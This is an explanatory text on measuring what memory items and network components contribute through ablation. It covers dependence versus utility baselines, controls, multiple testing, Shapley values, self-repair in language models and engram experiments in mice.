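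The second option shows what would happen if someone deleted the note in ordinary use. However, the next-ranked note may supply the same answer and hide the loss, as similar entries did in the audit by Raeesi and Roed.

Leaving a gap avoids the problem but shortens the input, and the gap itself may affect the model's response. Replacing the item with unrelated text of the same length keeps the input length constant, but that text can distract or mislead the model. If all three methods give about the same result, the tester can be more confident that the loss comes from the missing content.

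### Dependence, utility and content benefit

A suitable replacement still leaves the question of what the score should be compared with. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compressed Memory*, examine systems that turn a document into lists of numbers, which a language model then reads in place of the text. They separate three quantities. For a score S where higher is better,

$$
\begin{aligned}
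D &= S_{\text{intact}}-S_{\text{zero}}\\
U &= S_{\text{intact}}-S_{\text{alternative}}\\
C &= S_{\text{intact}}-S_{\text{constant}}
\end{aligned}
$$

D is dependence, the harm done by zeroing the memory of a model trained to use it. U is utility over a trained alternative, the model's advantage over a separate model trained without that memory. C is content benefit, its advantage over a model whose memory module received the same constant input for every document during training. That module can learn to help the language model, but it can't supply any facts about the current document.

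Oh and colleagues used 979 questions about scientific papers to measure D and C. An encoder converted the passages supporting each answer into a list of numbers, and a small network called a projector turned this list into a single input for the language model. The researchers kept the encoder and the language model fixed, and trained ten projectors on the documents and ten on the constant, which was the average of the training documents.

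The score for each answer was F1, which measures how far its words overlap with those of an accepted answer. If the accepted answer is "BERT", the answer "BERT" scores 100 and "They used BERT" scores 50, because two of its three words are extra.

| Training input | Score with projector intact | Score with projector output zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 19.98 | 6.82 |
| Same constant for every document | 12.54 | 6.82 |

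Zeroing either projector leaves the same language model and the same prompt, so both must score the same, S₀. We can therefore split the dependence on document memory into two parts by adding and subtracting the score of the constant:

$$
D_{\text{doc}} = S_{\text{doc}}-S_0 = (S_{\text{doc}}-S_{\text{const}})+(S_{\text{const}}-S_0) = C + D_{\text{const}}
$$

With the unrounded scores, the 13.16 points consist of 7.43 from the stored content and 5.73 that a projector can provide without ever having received a fact about the paper. Attributing all 13.16 points to the stored content would overestimate its value by more than three quarters. Perhaps the constant helps the language model answer in a more suitable form, since F1 penalises extra words.

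The document content did help, and the 95 per cent interval for C runs from 6.15 to 8.75. Poor tuning of the constant doesn't explain this, because a wider search for training settings left 92 per cent of the difference in loss on the development questions. But C isn't exactly the share of the score that comes from information, because a projector with a constant input can only produce one output and so is also less flexible. The compressed memory was also much less useful than the original text. In a related experiment that trained the language model itself, the version with compressed passages scored 21.2, and the version with the same passages as text scored 62.5.

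The same projectors show how replacement text can mislead. Substituting other text of exactly equal length from the same paper lowered the score to 4.74, compared with 6.82 with zeros. The measured loss was therefore 15.24 points instead of 13.16, even though the removed passage was the same.

### Systems that depend on memory without benefiting from it

A model can depend heavily on its memory and still do worse than a model trained without it. Oh and colleagues compared nine memory systems on generated stories that mention a value early and require it much later. The comparison models could use only the recent text. In four of the systems, D was positive and U was negative. The table gives the loss on the token that identifies the value, so lower is better here and the subtractions for D and U are reversed. CCM, one of the five systems with a positive U, is included for comparison.

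| System | Intact | Memory zeroed | Trained without memory | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 2.46 | 8.94 | 1.85 | 6.48 | −0.61 |
| H₂O | 2.07 | 9.76 | 1.85 | 7.69 | −0.22 |
| xRAG | 3.21 | 10.00 | 2.28 | 6.79 | −0.93 |
| LoCoCo | 3.65 | 10.01 | 2.23 | 6.37 | −1.41 |
| CCM | 0.08 | 9.99 | 2.23 | 9.91 | 2.15 |

The first four systems were bad at the task even with their memory intact, so D alone isn't enough to conclude that all five memories were valuable. A loss of 2.07 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 3.65 to less than 3 per cent. The five systems with a positive U typically gave the correct token more than 90 per cent. The results therefore don't show that a memory system that works well can have negative utility.

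The training was also unequal. For StreamingLLM and H₂O, the model that received the memory had 24 training updates, while its alternative had 759. On a second task, which required predicting repeated words in books, StreamingLLM, H₂O and LoCoCo had positive utilities. A negative U depends on how both models were trained, and it may disappear if either training procedure changes.

A smaller experiment shows why zeroing a nearly useless memory can do harm. In a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama, zeroing the memory raised the loss by 0.107, but the model did 0.029 worse than one trained without memory. Replacing the memory with that of another story changed the loss by only 0.0002, so the model evidently needed a memory signal of the usual kind but hardly depended on which story it came from. C was also close to zero, at −0.001. This model named the right value only 14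 per cent of the time. Oh and colleagues also did not establish that D was still positive and U still negative when they gave both models the same starting weights and equal opportunities for tuning.

A positive U can also mislead. When the researchers trained a memory model and its alternative only on the tokens that mattered, the memory model's loss rose from 2.32 to 2.49 and the alternative's rose from 2.32 to 3.27. U, the gap between the two losses, grew from about zero to 0.78 even though both models got worse. Choosing evenly among the possible values would have given a loss of 1.89, better than either model. The constant-input model had a loss of 2.46, so the advantage didn't require any content from the stories. Reporting each model's loss along with the difference makes such cases easy to spot.

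### A passage from another question

Comparing a memory with no memory raises a similar problem. Oh and colleagues used 11,313 TriviaQA questions to test the released version of xRAG, which compresses a passage into one input for a language model. They gave xRAG the passage retrieved for the question, a passage retrieved for another question, or no passage. F1 again measures word overlap, and the last column gives the share of outputs that contain an accepted answer.

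| Input | F1 | Contains an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 19.38 | 57.0% |
| Another question's passage | 24.78 | 56.5% |
| Retrieved passage | 29.88 | 65.7% |

The retrieved passage raises F1 by 10.50 points over no document, but a passage from another question raises it by 5.40. Only the remaining 5.10 points are evidence that the right passage helps more than another one. This comparison is imperfect because the passage from another question may happen to contain the answer, and the retrieved one may not.

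The last column shows that the wrong passage did not detectably increase the number of outputs containing a correct answer. Outputs with the wrong passage were shorter on average, about 22 tokens instead of 27, so the compressed passage may have led the model to write fewer extra words, although the researchers did not isolate the cause. The retrieved passage scored 9.3 percentage points higher than the wrong passage in the last column, so the conclusion that its content matters is more secure than the F1 scores alone suggest.

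Training can change the effect of a wrong passage. On the questions about scientific papers, the released language model scored 10.90 with a passage from another paper and 6.60 with none, though the two figures come from separate runs. After the model was trained to use correct passages, its score fell to 7.15 with wrong passages and rose from 14.21 to 21.29 with correct ones. The wrong passage is therefore not a fixed baseline, because a model that has learned to rely on its memory will also lose more accuracy when the memory is wrong.

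### Removing and retraining

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced Remove and Retrain, a test of how important a network's input features are. The experimenter removes the features and trains a new model on the remaining data, so the model is not tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Remove and Retrain tests whether a model could have done as well without something. This is the question behind U, and it helps in deciding whether to build a memory at all. Ordinary ablation tests whether the existing model relies on the memory. The two results can differ greatly. Switching off Engram's table removed most of a model's score on TriviaQA, but a model trained without a table did almost as well as the intact model.

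A small loss after retraining without the note about Wednesdays would show that the note was replaceable, perhaps by the practice's website, but the present assistant could still be using it. The same caution applies to brains. In the birds Otchy's group studied, song recovered after permanent brain damage because the remaining tissue had adapted.

Li and Janson object to retraining for interpretation because it changes the model under study. One could instead train a network from the start with random components switched off, so that it learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Zero ablation would then cause little spoofing. But this training also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes the role of each one harder to identify.

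### Controls for the procedure and for chance

Deleting an item removes its content, but it may also shorten a file, move other text or disturb a network's signals. To control for these side effects, a tester can use a sham deletion, which follows the same procedure but leaves the content of interest in place. A sham operation on an animal is similar, in that it includes the surgery but removes no tissue. For a note, the tester can delete an irrelevant passage of the same length from a similar position.

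Oh and colleagues made this comparison by hiding either the text that supported an answer or equally long text elsewhere in the story. Hiding the supporting text raised xRAG's loss by 1.27 more than hiding the other text did. For StreamingLLM, the difference was only 0.002, even though zeroing its entire memory had raised the loss by 6.48. That larger increase is therefore not evidence that StreamingLLM used the relevant part of the story. The system keeps a limited number of earlier positions, so it may already have discarded the supporting text.

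Ablating random items provides a similar check when the experimenter has selected items for a supposed function. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five attention heads selected for a set of mathematics problems lowered the score by 40.6 points, and replacing their outputs with the mean lowered it by 36.3. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 points, so most of the effect was specific to the selected heads. In the study of grammar units, by contrast, mean ablation lowered performance by 7.88 per cent for the selected units and 5.82 per cent for random units, so most of the loss would have occurred with random units too. Random items are the fairest control when they resemble the selected ones in size and in how often the system uses them.

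Repeated runs show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. In the medical practice example, the ablation effect of 4 on bookings has a standard error of about 2.7 if the trials are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect of 7 on questions about opening hours is much less likely to be due to chance.

A fixed model can give different answers under different settings. When Oh and colleagues processed the TriviaQA questions in batches of four instead of one at a time, 9,905 of the 11,313 answers changed, and the F1 score without a document fell from 43.5 to 19.4. An experimenter who ran the intact system one way and the ablated system the other could mistake this drop for a large effect of memory. When the questions were processed one at a time, passages from other questions increased the share of outputs containing a correct answer by 2.4 points. The main runs,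 which used batches of four, did not show this increase. For trained memories, results can also vary with the order of the training examples, so the researchers trained ten copies of each projector.

Chance becomes a larger problem when researchers test every item in a store. Suppose none of 10,000 items has any effect on any of 20 tasks. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false finding one time in twenty, so the expected number is

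$$
10{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.05 = 10{,}000
$$

About half of these would look like losses and half like improvements. If the tests are independent, an ineffective item has a probability of 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 per cent, of appearing to affect exactly one task, so nearly 3,800 ineffective items would seem to be specialised for a single task.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 200,000 tests, each result would have to reach a level of 0.00000025, and the expected number of false findings would fall to 0.05. Real effects would also become hard to detect. With twenty trials before a deletion and twenty after, a drop from a perfect score would be significant at this level on a standard test only if the score fell from 20 to 4 or lower. Another approach is to use the first round to choose candidates and test them again on new trials.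 Of 10,000 false findings, only about 250 would again show a significant effect in the same direction.

In a well-known example from brain imaging, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon in 2009 and found apparent brain activity, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of places tested. *Go Figure* (2025), an article on presenting such images, notes that the study's only figure showed the uncorrected result and that many readers misunderstood its message. Corrections cover only the tests that researchers count. Oh and colleagues adjusted their main TriviaQA results for fifteen comparisons, but warn that their intervals do not account for having chosen among different analyses.

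*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem with false positives and should treat its claims as statistical inferences about causes. It adds that correcting for many tests won't be enough, because neural networks often contain several structures that can each produce the same behaviour on its own.

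## Items that matter although removing them changes nothing

When two components can each produce the same behaviour, removing either one may leave the score unchanged. Suppose the assistant at the medical practice scores 1 for giving the right Wednesday closing time and 0 otherwise, and consider three pairs of notes. The duplicate notes read "closes at 1 pm on Wednesdays" and "no Wednesday appointments after we close at 1 pm", so either is enough. The linked notes read "on Wednesdays we close when the pharmacy does" and "the pharmacy closes at 1 pm", so the assistant needs both. The irrelevant notes are about invoices, and the assistant gets the closing time from the practice's website.

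| | Duplicate notes | Linked notes | Irrelevant notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both notes, v(12) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with note 1 only, v(1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with note 2 only, v(2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with neither, v(∅) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting one note | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of deleting both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each note | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

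Deleting one duplicate note doesn't change the score, and neither does deleting one irrelevant note, although the assistant can't answer without at least one of the duplicates. Deleting both duplicates lowers the score by 1 point, as does deleting both linked notes, but the effects of deleting each note alone sum to 0 for the duplicates and 2 for the linked notes.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, avoids this. It starts from an empty store, adds the items in some order, and credits each item with the change in score when it arrives. It then averages over all orders. If v(S) is the score with only the items in S, and P is the set of items that come before item i in the order π, the value of item i among n items is

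$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P\cup\{i\})-v(P)\big]$$

Two notes can be added in only two orders. With the duplicates, the first note added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. With the linked notes, the score rises from 0 to 1 only when the second is added. Each note is first in one order and second in the other, so its value is ½ in both cases. The values now add up to the 1 point that each pair is worth, but they no longer distinguish duplicates from linked notes.

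The interaction between the notes does:

$$I = v(12)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction I measures how much the contribution of one note changes when the other is present. For the duplicates it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the linked notes it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The last term is the score without either note, so an experimenter can calculate I only after deleting both notes together. I also equals the sum of the two single effects minus the joint effect, which is often the easiest way to calculate it from published results.

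### Deleting groups of components

In trained networks, the effect of removing several components together can be much larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports tests on ten transformers trained on a sorting task. Removing single components from a selected group lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8. Part of this gap would arise without any redundancy, because removing several components should lower accuracy more than removing one. But in one of the ten networks, the single removals slightly raised accuracy, while removing the whole group lowered it from 73 per cent to zero, a drop that the sum of the single effects would not have predicted.

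*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a positive interaction within a group of attention heads, between the five that respond most strongly to repeated text and the rest. In four models, the effects of removing these two parts separately added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. As with the linked notes, much of each part's contribution depended on the other part being present.

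Deleting heads jointly again makes it hard to construct a control. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which left too few other heads in those layers for a separate control set of the same size. Removing so much of a network may also damage capabilities unrelated to the group's function.

### Copies that were there all along

Deleting an item can leave a score unchanged for two reasons. The store may already hold a second copy of the information, which keeps working as before. Or another component may change what it does in response to the loss. We can tell these apart by recording the remaining components before and after the deletion. In mice, researchers switched off some cells and found with this method that previously silent cells had become active.

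If an assistant retrieves only the best match from a text store, deleting one of two duplicate notes makes it retrieve the other, as happened with near-duplicate facts in the audit by Raeesi and Roed. The remaining note is unchanged, but the assistant did not read it before the deletion.

*RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory in which one store can partly substitute for another. A "subconscious" store keeps every exchange with the user word for word. When a new exchange resembles at least five earlier ones, a language model writes a summary for the episodic store. The model then compares the summary with the original exchanges and saves any details missing from the summary as separate facts in the semantic store.

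The researchers disabled one store at a time and tested the agent on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations:

| Store removed | Score | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.10 | |
| Original exchanges | 51.88 | 29.22 |
| Episodic summaries | 79.94 | 1.16 |
| Semantic facts | 70.58 | 10.52 |

The original exchanges matter most because anything that never recurred is stored only there. The summaries seem almost useless, and Dai and colleagues attribute this to the semantic facts, which can supply much of the missing evidence. The agent looks up a fixed number of items in each store, so removing the summaries should not change which facts it retrieves. It already had those facts alongside the summaries, so the two stores overlap.

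Another variant shows that the summaries contribute more than the 1.16 points lost by deleting them once they are finished. In this variant, the language model extracted facts directly from the conversations, without a summary to compare them with, and the agent again answered without summaries. The score fell by 6.88 points to 74.22, because the summaries had helped to produce better facts. Some of the difference may come from the instructions for extracting facts, which the researchers also had to change.

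Disabling one store at a time doesn't measure the interaction between summaries and facts. If the two contributed independently, removing both would lower the score by 1.16 + 10.52 points, to 69.42. A much lower score would confirm that each compensates when the other is removed.

### Self-repair in language models

The best-known examples of active compensation come from attention heads. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as one in which Mary gives John an apple. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Removing these heads led others, which the researchers called backup heads, to take over part of the copying.

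*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured changes in the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

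They compared two measures for each layer. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit while all other layers keep their normal outputs. Its total effect is the change in the logit under resample ablation, which lets the outputs of later layers change too. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We might have expected it to be at least as large, since a removal can also disturb later layers.

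In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. These changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. Wang's group had suspected that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. But Chinchilla's developers had not used dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

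Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

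Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. We therefore can't correct a measured ablation effect by adding a standard percentage. Rushing and Nanda point out that incomplete repair still leaves a signal. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so an experimenter can often identify them even if ablation understates their effects.

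Some of the repair doesn't come from any other head or layer taking over. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides its running signal by a number S that grows with the size of the signal. Removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, which magnifies everything that remains. If D is the head's direct effect, and the replacement has none, then

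$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}-\frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The formula gives a change of 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the measured repair is 0.19 even though no later component has responded to the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling can make up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. In the head they examined most closely for this effect, zero ablation shrank the signal on every token they analysed, and resample ablation did so on about 91 per cent.

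### Backup or weaker opposition?

The two changes that McGrath's group found have different implications for interpretation. Suppose a component adds 1 to the right answer in both of these networks:

| | Other component before | Other component after | Output before | Output after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition weakens | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Backup takes over | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

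In both rows, the direct effect is 1, the loss is 0.3 and the measured repair is 0.7. In the first network, the other component was already cancelling most of the removed component's contribution, so 0.3 is a fair measure of what the removed component achieved. In the second network, the removed component had supplied the whole answer, and the loss was only 0.3 because a substitute took over. We can distinguish the two networks by recording the other component, but not from the total effect.

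In GPT-2 small, a good part of the repair happens because heads that oppose the prediction do so less strongly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) analyses two heads that suppress a name when earlier heads have already predicted it. Removing the three name movers leaves these two heads with less to suppress, which accounts for 39 per cent of the response in later heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further, arguing that much apparent self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model.

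Tests on newer models have found such opposition without removing anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The pattern was absent early in training, so the models had learned it.

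When Patrawala and colleagues cancelled a layer's contribution completely, the next layer stopped opposing it and began to add a similar contribution, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that this puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that the compensation may come from a separate mechanism. They also found no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, where researchers first discovered backup heads, so such opposition can't explain every case of self-repair.

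*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two kinds of repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. With ten retrieval heads removed, later components restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components other than the heads known to suppress copying. With twenty or more removed, these other components contributed at least twice as much as the weakening of the suppressing heads. But their total includes every remaining component whose contribution changed, so some of it may come from feed-forward layers that opposed the answer less. Similar repair appeared in Pythia-410M when the researchers stored the heads' weights less precisely instead of removing the heads, which suggests that repair isn't only a reaction to missing outputs.

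Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by their ablation effects and checks where eight known backups appear. When the model is intact, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The method then removes the three name movers and measures how much the effect of each remaining head grows. When the heads are ranked by this growth instead, the figure rises to 94 per cent, because a backup does more when the heads it replaces are missing. This growth is the interaction with its sign reversed.

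This method worked because researchers already knew which three heads to remove first. *HydraHead* (2026), which scores heads in the newer model Qwen3-1.7B, acknowledges that removing one head at a time underestimates the importance of heads with backups.

### Which stored cases can go

Case-based reasoning systems, an older kind of AI, store solved problems and adapt their solutions to new ones. Searching the collection takes longer as it grows, so a designer may want to delete redundant cases while keeping the system able to solve every problem it could solve before.

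Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, based their deletion method on two definitions. A case's coverage is the set of problems it can help to solve, and a problem's reachability is the set of cases that can solve it. A case is pivotal if deleting it leaves a problem that no other case can solve. It is auxiliary if another case covers everything it covers and more. Support cases form groups with identical coverage, so the system needs one case from each group. Spanning cases connect regions that other cases cover separately.

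Here are four invented cases and five problems:

| Case | Problems it can solve | Problems lost if deleted alone | Shapley value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | Pivotal |
| B | 2, 3 | None | 1 | Auxiliary |
| C | 4, 5 | None | 1 | Support |
| D | 4, 5 | None | 1 | Support |

The Shapley values are easy to calculate if the score is the number of problems solved. When several cases can solve a problem, whichever comes first in the order gets the credit, so on average they share it equally:

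$$\phi_c=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{Coverage}(c)}\frac{1}{|\text{Reachable}(p)|}$$

Case A gets 1 for problem 1 and ½ each for problems 2 and 3. The other three cases get 1 each, and the total is 5. B, C and D have the same ablation effect and the same Shapley value, but they are not equally dispensable. We can delete B with either C or D and still solve all five problems, but if we delete both C and D, we lose problems 4 and 5.

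Smyth and Keane tested the method on a system that estimated house prices from 50 stored cases. Of these, 20 were pivotal, five were auxiliary, and 25 were support cases in seven groups. Any one of the 30 auxiliary and support cases could be deleted without reducing the set of problems the system could solve. But preserving that set required all 20 pivotal cases and one case from each support group, so at most 23 of the 30 could be deleted together.

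They then let the system learn from 160 problems but store no more than 75 cases. Deleting auxiliary cases first, then support, spanning and pivotal cases, kept its success rate at 100 per cent. Random deletion reduced it to 86 per cent. A standard policy of deleting the cases that saved the least time, regardless of what the other cases covered, reduced it to 80 per cent.

No one can list every problem a system might meet, so Smyth and Keane treat the stored cases as a sample of future problems. If the sample is unrepresentative, a case that looks auxiliary may be the only one that can solve a later problem. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, add that coverage can be a poor guide to performance when some problems occur much more often than others. In the table, losing the ability to solve problem 1 matters little if that problem comes up once a year.

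### The cost of testing every combination

An exact Shapley value normally requires the score of every possible subset of items, and n items have 2ⁿ subsets. The assistant's five notes give a manageable 32 versions of its memory to test, but fifty items would give about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing only single items and pairs requires fewer tests, but 10,000 items still have almost 50 million pairs. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy, because if three notes contain the same closing time, deleting any two of them changes nothing.

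The usual solution is to sample. The experimenter puts the items in a random order, adds them one at a time, records how the score changes at each step, and repeats this with new orders. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, give a number of orders that is enough to keep the error for every one of N items below ε with probability 1 − δ:

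$$T=\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Here r is the range of possible changes in score. For fifty items, changes between 0 and 1, a maximum error of 0.05 and a probability of 95 per cent, T is about 1,520 orders. Each order takes fifty tests, for a total of about 76,000 tests.

That is far fewer than a quadrillion, but an error of 0.05 may be too large. If the full store raises the score by 1, the fifty values add up to 1 and average only 0.02. Reducing the maximum error to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many tests, or about 7.6 million. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer tests may be enough in practice, but each test of an agent like those on the simulated island can take an hour.

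### An exact shortcut for nearest neighbours

For one simple kind of memory, Jia and colleagues found a way to calculate exact Shapley values without testing subsets. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and labels a new one by looking at the K most similar. The score is the number of these K examples with the correct label, divided by K. Number the N stored examples from the most similar to the least, and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 otherwise. Then

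$$\phi_N=\frac{c_N}{N},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

We start with the least similar example and work back to the most similar. Suppose the medical practice sorts messages from patients by copying the label of the single most similar earlier message, so K = 1. A new message is urgent, and the four stored messages, in order of similarity, have the labels urgent, urgent, routine and urgent. The calculation is

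$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_4&=\tfrac14\\
\phi_3&=\tfrac14+(0-1)\cdot\tfrac13=-\tfrac1{12}\\
\phi_2&=-\tfrac1{12}+(1-0)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac5{12}\\
\phi_1&=\tfrac5{12}+(1-1)\cdot 1=\tfrac5{12}
\end{aligned}
$$

The values add up to 1, the score of the full store. The recursion works because messages next to each other in the ranking affect the score almost identically. With K = 1, replacing message 3 with message 2 can change the label only if message 1 has not yet arrived, which is true half of the time and gives the factor of ½ in the third line.

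Sorting the examples by similarity takes most of the computing time, so the method is fast enough for millions of them. For several new messages, we average the values. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) describes nearest neighbours as the only common machine-learning model known to have an exact method this efficient. The method relies on a score that only counts correct labels. A language model that combines several retrieved notes into an answer doesn't meet this condition, because the notes may be useful only together.

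### What averaging leaves out

Deleting any one of the four messages would have no effect, since the most similar remaining message would still be urgent. Much of the credit in the Shapley values comes from stores that the practice has never had, so the values are less informative than they look. Message 4 gets ¼ because it would supply the right label if it were alone in the store. Message 3 gets a negative value because it would supply the wrong label if messages 1 and 2 were missing. With the actual store, the classifier uses neither message 3 nor message 4 to label the new message.

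How much these imaginary stores should count depends on the purpose. Jia and colleagues wanted to divide a payment among people who supply data, such as patients who share medical records. It seems fair to pay two patients equally if their records are interchangeable, and also if their records are useful only together. Someone who wants to know what the records do in a system, or which ones it can lose, has to treat these two cases differently.

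An experimenter who samples orders can recover some of this information by keeping the individual scores as well as the averages. When item j comes immediately after item i in an order, the procedure already measures the score before either is added, with only i added, and with both added. One more test, with only j added, gives the interaction between i and j in that particular store.

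## When the ability is lost but the information remains

A system can lose an ability even though the information it needs is still there. Suppose the assistant at the medical practice has the Wednesday closing time stored in its network weights instead of in a note, and it gives the wrong time after someone changes those weights. The change may have erased the information, or the information may still be in the weights but no longer be retrieved by the question. The change may also have damaged the assistant so badly that it now gets most questions wrong.

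One wrong answer fits all of these explanations, but further tests can help to separate them:

| Test | Information gone | Present but not reached | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about unrelated facts it used to know | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| State the closing time in the prompt | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| Try another cue that does not give the answer away | Wrong | Sometimes right | Often wrong |

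Asking unrelated questions and supplying the answer can reveal general damage. Only trying a new cue can distinguish lost information from lost access, and the result is informative only if the cue restores the ability. If it doesn't, the tester may just not have found the right cue.

### Restoring a lost memory with light

Amnesia researchers faced this problem long before neural networks. When someone can't recall a memory, it may no longer exist, or it may persist with nothing to revive it. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, a paper on lost spatial memory, quotes an old discussion that calls these two explanations "equally warranted".

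Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, tested this in mice. They gave the mice electric shocks in a box. A mouse that remembers the shocks freezes in fear when it is put back in the box. Immediately after the shocks, they injected some mice with anisomycin, which blocks protein production and so disrupts the formation of lasting memories. The others received saline.

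The researchers had also made active neurons sensitive to light. They used a virus to deliver a gene to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The gene codes for a protein that makes neurons fire under blue light. It switched on only in active neurons, and only while the mice were not receiving another drug, doxycycline. The researchers withdrew doxycycline about a day before the training and resumed it afterwards, which labelled neurons that were active around the time of the shocks.

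| Days after training | Test | Saline | Anisomycin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return to the training box | Froze | Froze much less |
| 2 | Different box, light off | Did not freeze | Did not freeze |
| 2 | Different box, light on | Froze | Froze about as much as the saline group |
| 3 | Return to the training box | Froze | Froze less |

Two controls showed that the light alone did not cause the freezing. Mice that had visited the training box without receiving shocks also had labelled cells, but they did not freeze when the light was on. In other mice, the researchers suppressed CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, during training to prevent the memory from forming. Light on the labelled cells then had no effect.

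Relearning can't explain the recovery either, because the mice received no more shocks. General damage is unlikely, since the mice could still freeze and the same drug caused no amnesia when the researchers gave it a day after training. The method also worked with cycloheximide, a second drug that inhibits protein production, and with cells in the lateral amygdala, where Han's group had eliminated a similar fear by killing neurons.

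The effect also occurs in ordinary forgetting, not just in amnesia caused by drugs. Mice normally forget fears they learn in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes an experiment on mice that had received shocks at 17 days old. When the researchers stimulated the labelled cells at 63 days old, the mice froze. Mice that had as many labelled cells but had received no shocks in infancy did not freeze.

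### What the light experiments show about storage

Ryan and colleagues also found that labelled cells in the saline group had stronger synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, than unlabelled cells nearby. Labelled cells in the amnesic mice did not. But in both groups, labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to labelled cells in CA3, the next part of the hippocampus, than to unlabelled cells there. Ryan and colleagues therefore suggested that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that stronger synapses help natural cues trigger its recall.

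One reason for caution is that the light replaces part of normal recall. The virus had marked the cells that were active during training, so the researchers could find them without relying on the mouse's memory. Freezing under the light shows that the route from these cells to the fear response survived, but not that the sight and smell of the box could still activate the cells.

Another experiment partly fills this gap. The researchers labelled cells while mice explored a box without shocks, then gave the mice anisomycin or saline. Later, they stimulated those cells with light while shocking the mice. The mice then froze in the box they had explored but not in a different one, and the anisomycin group froze about as much as the saline group. Control mice that received no light froze in neither box. Some of the link from the explored box to its cells must therefore have survived the anisomycin,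 although the stimulation may have strengthened it.

Evidence about the connections is mixed. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, found no preferential wiring among the neurons in CA3 and CA1 that were active during learning. This is compatible with the result for connections from the dentate gyrus to CA3, but it counts against a general rule that cells active in the same memory connect preferentially to each other.

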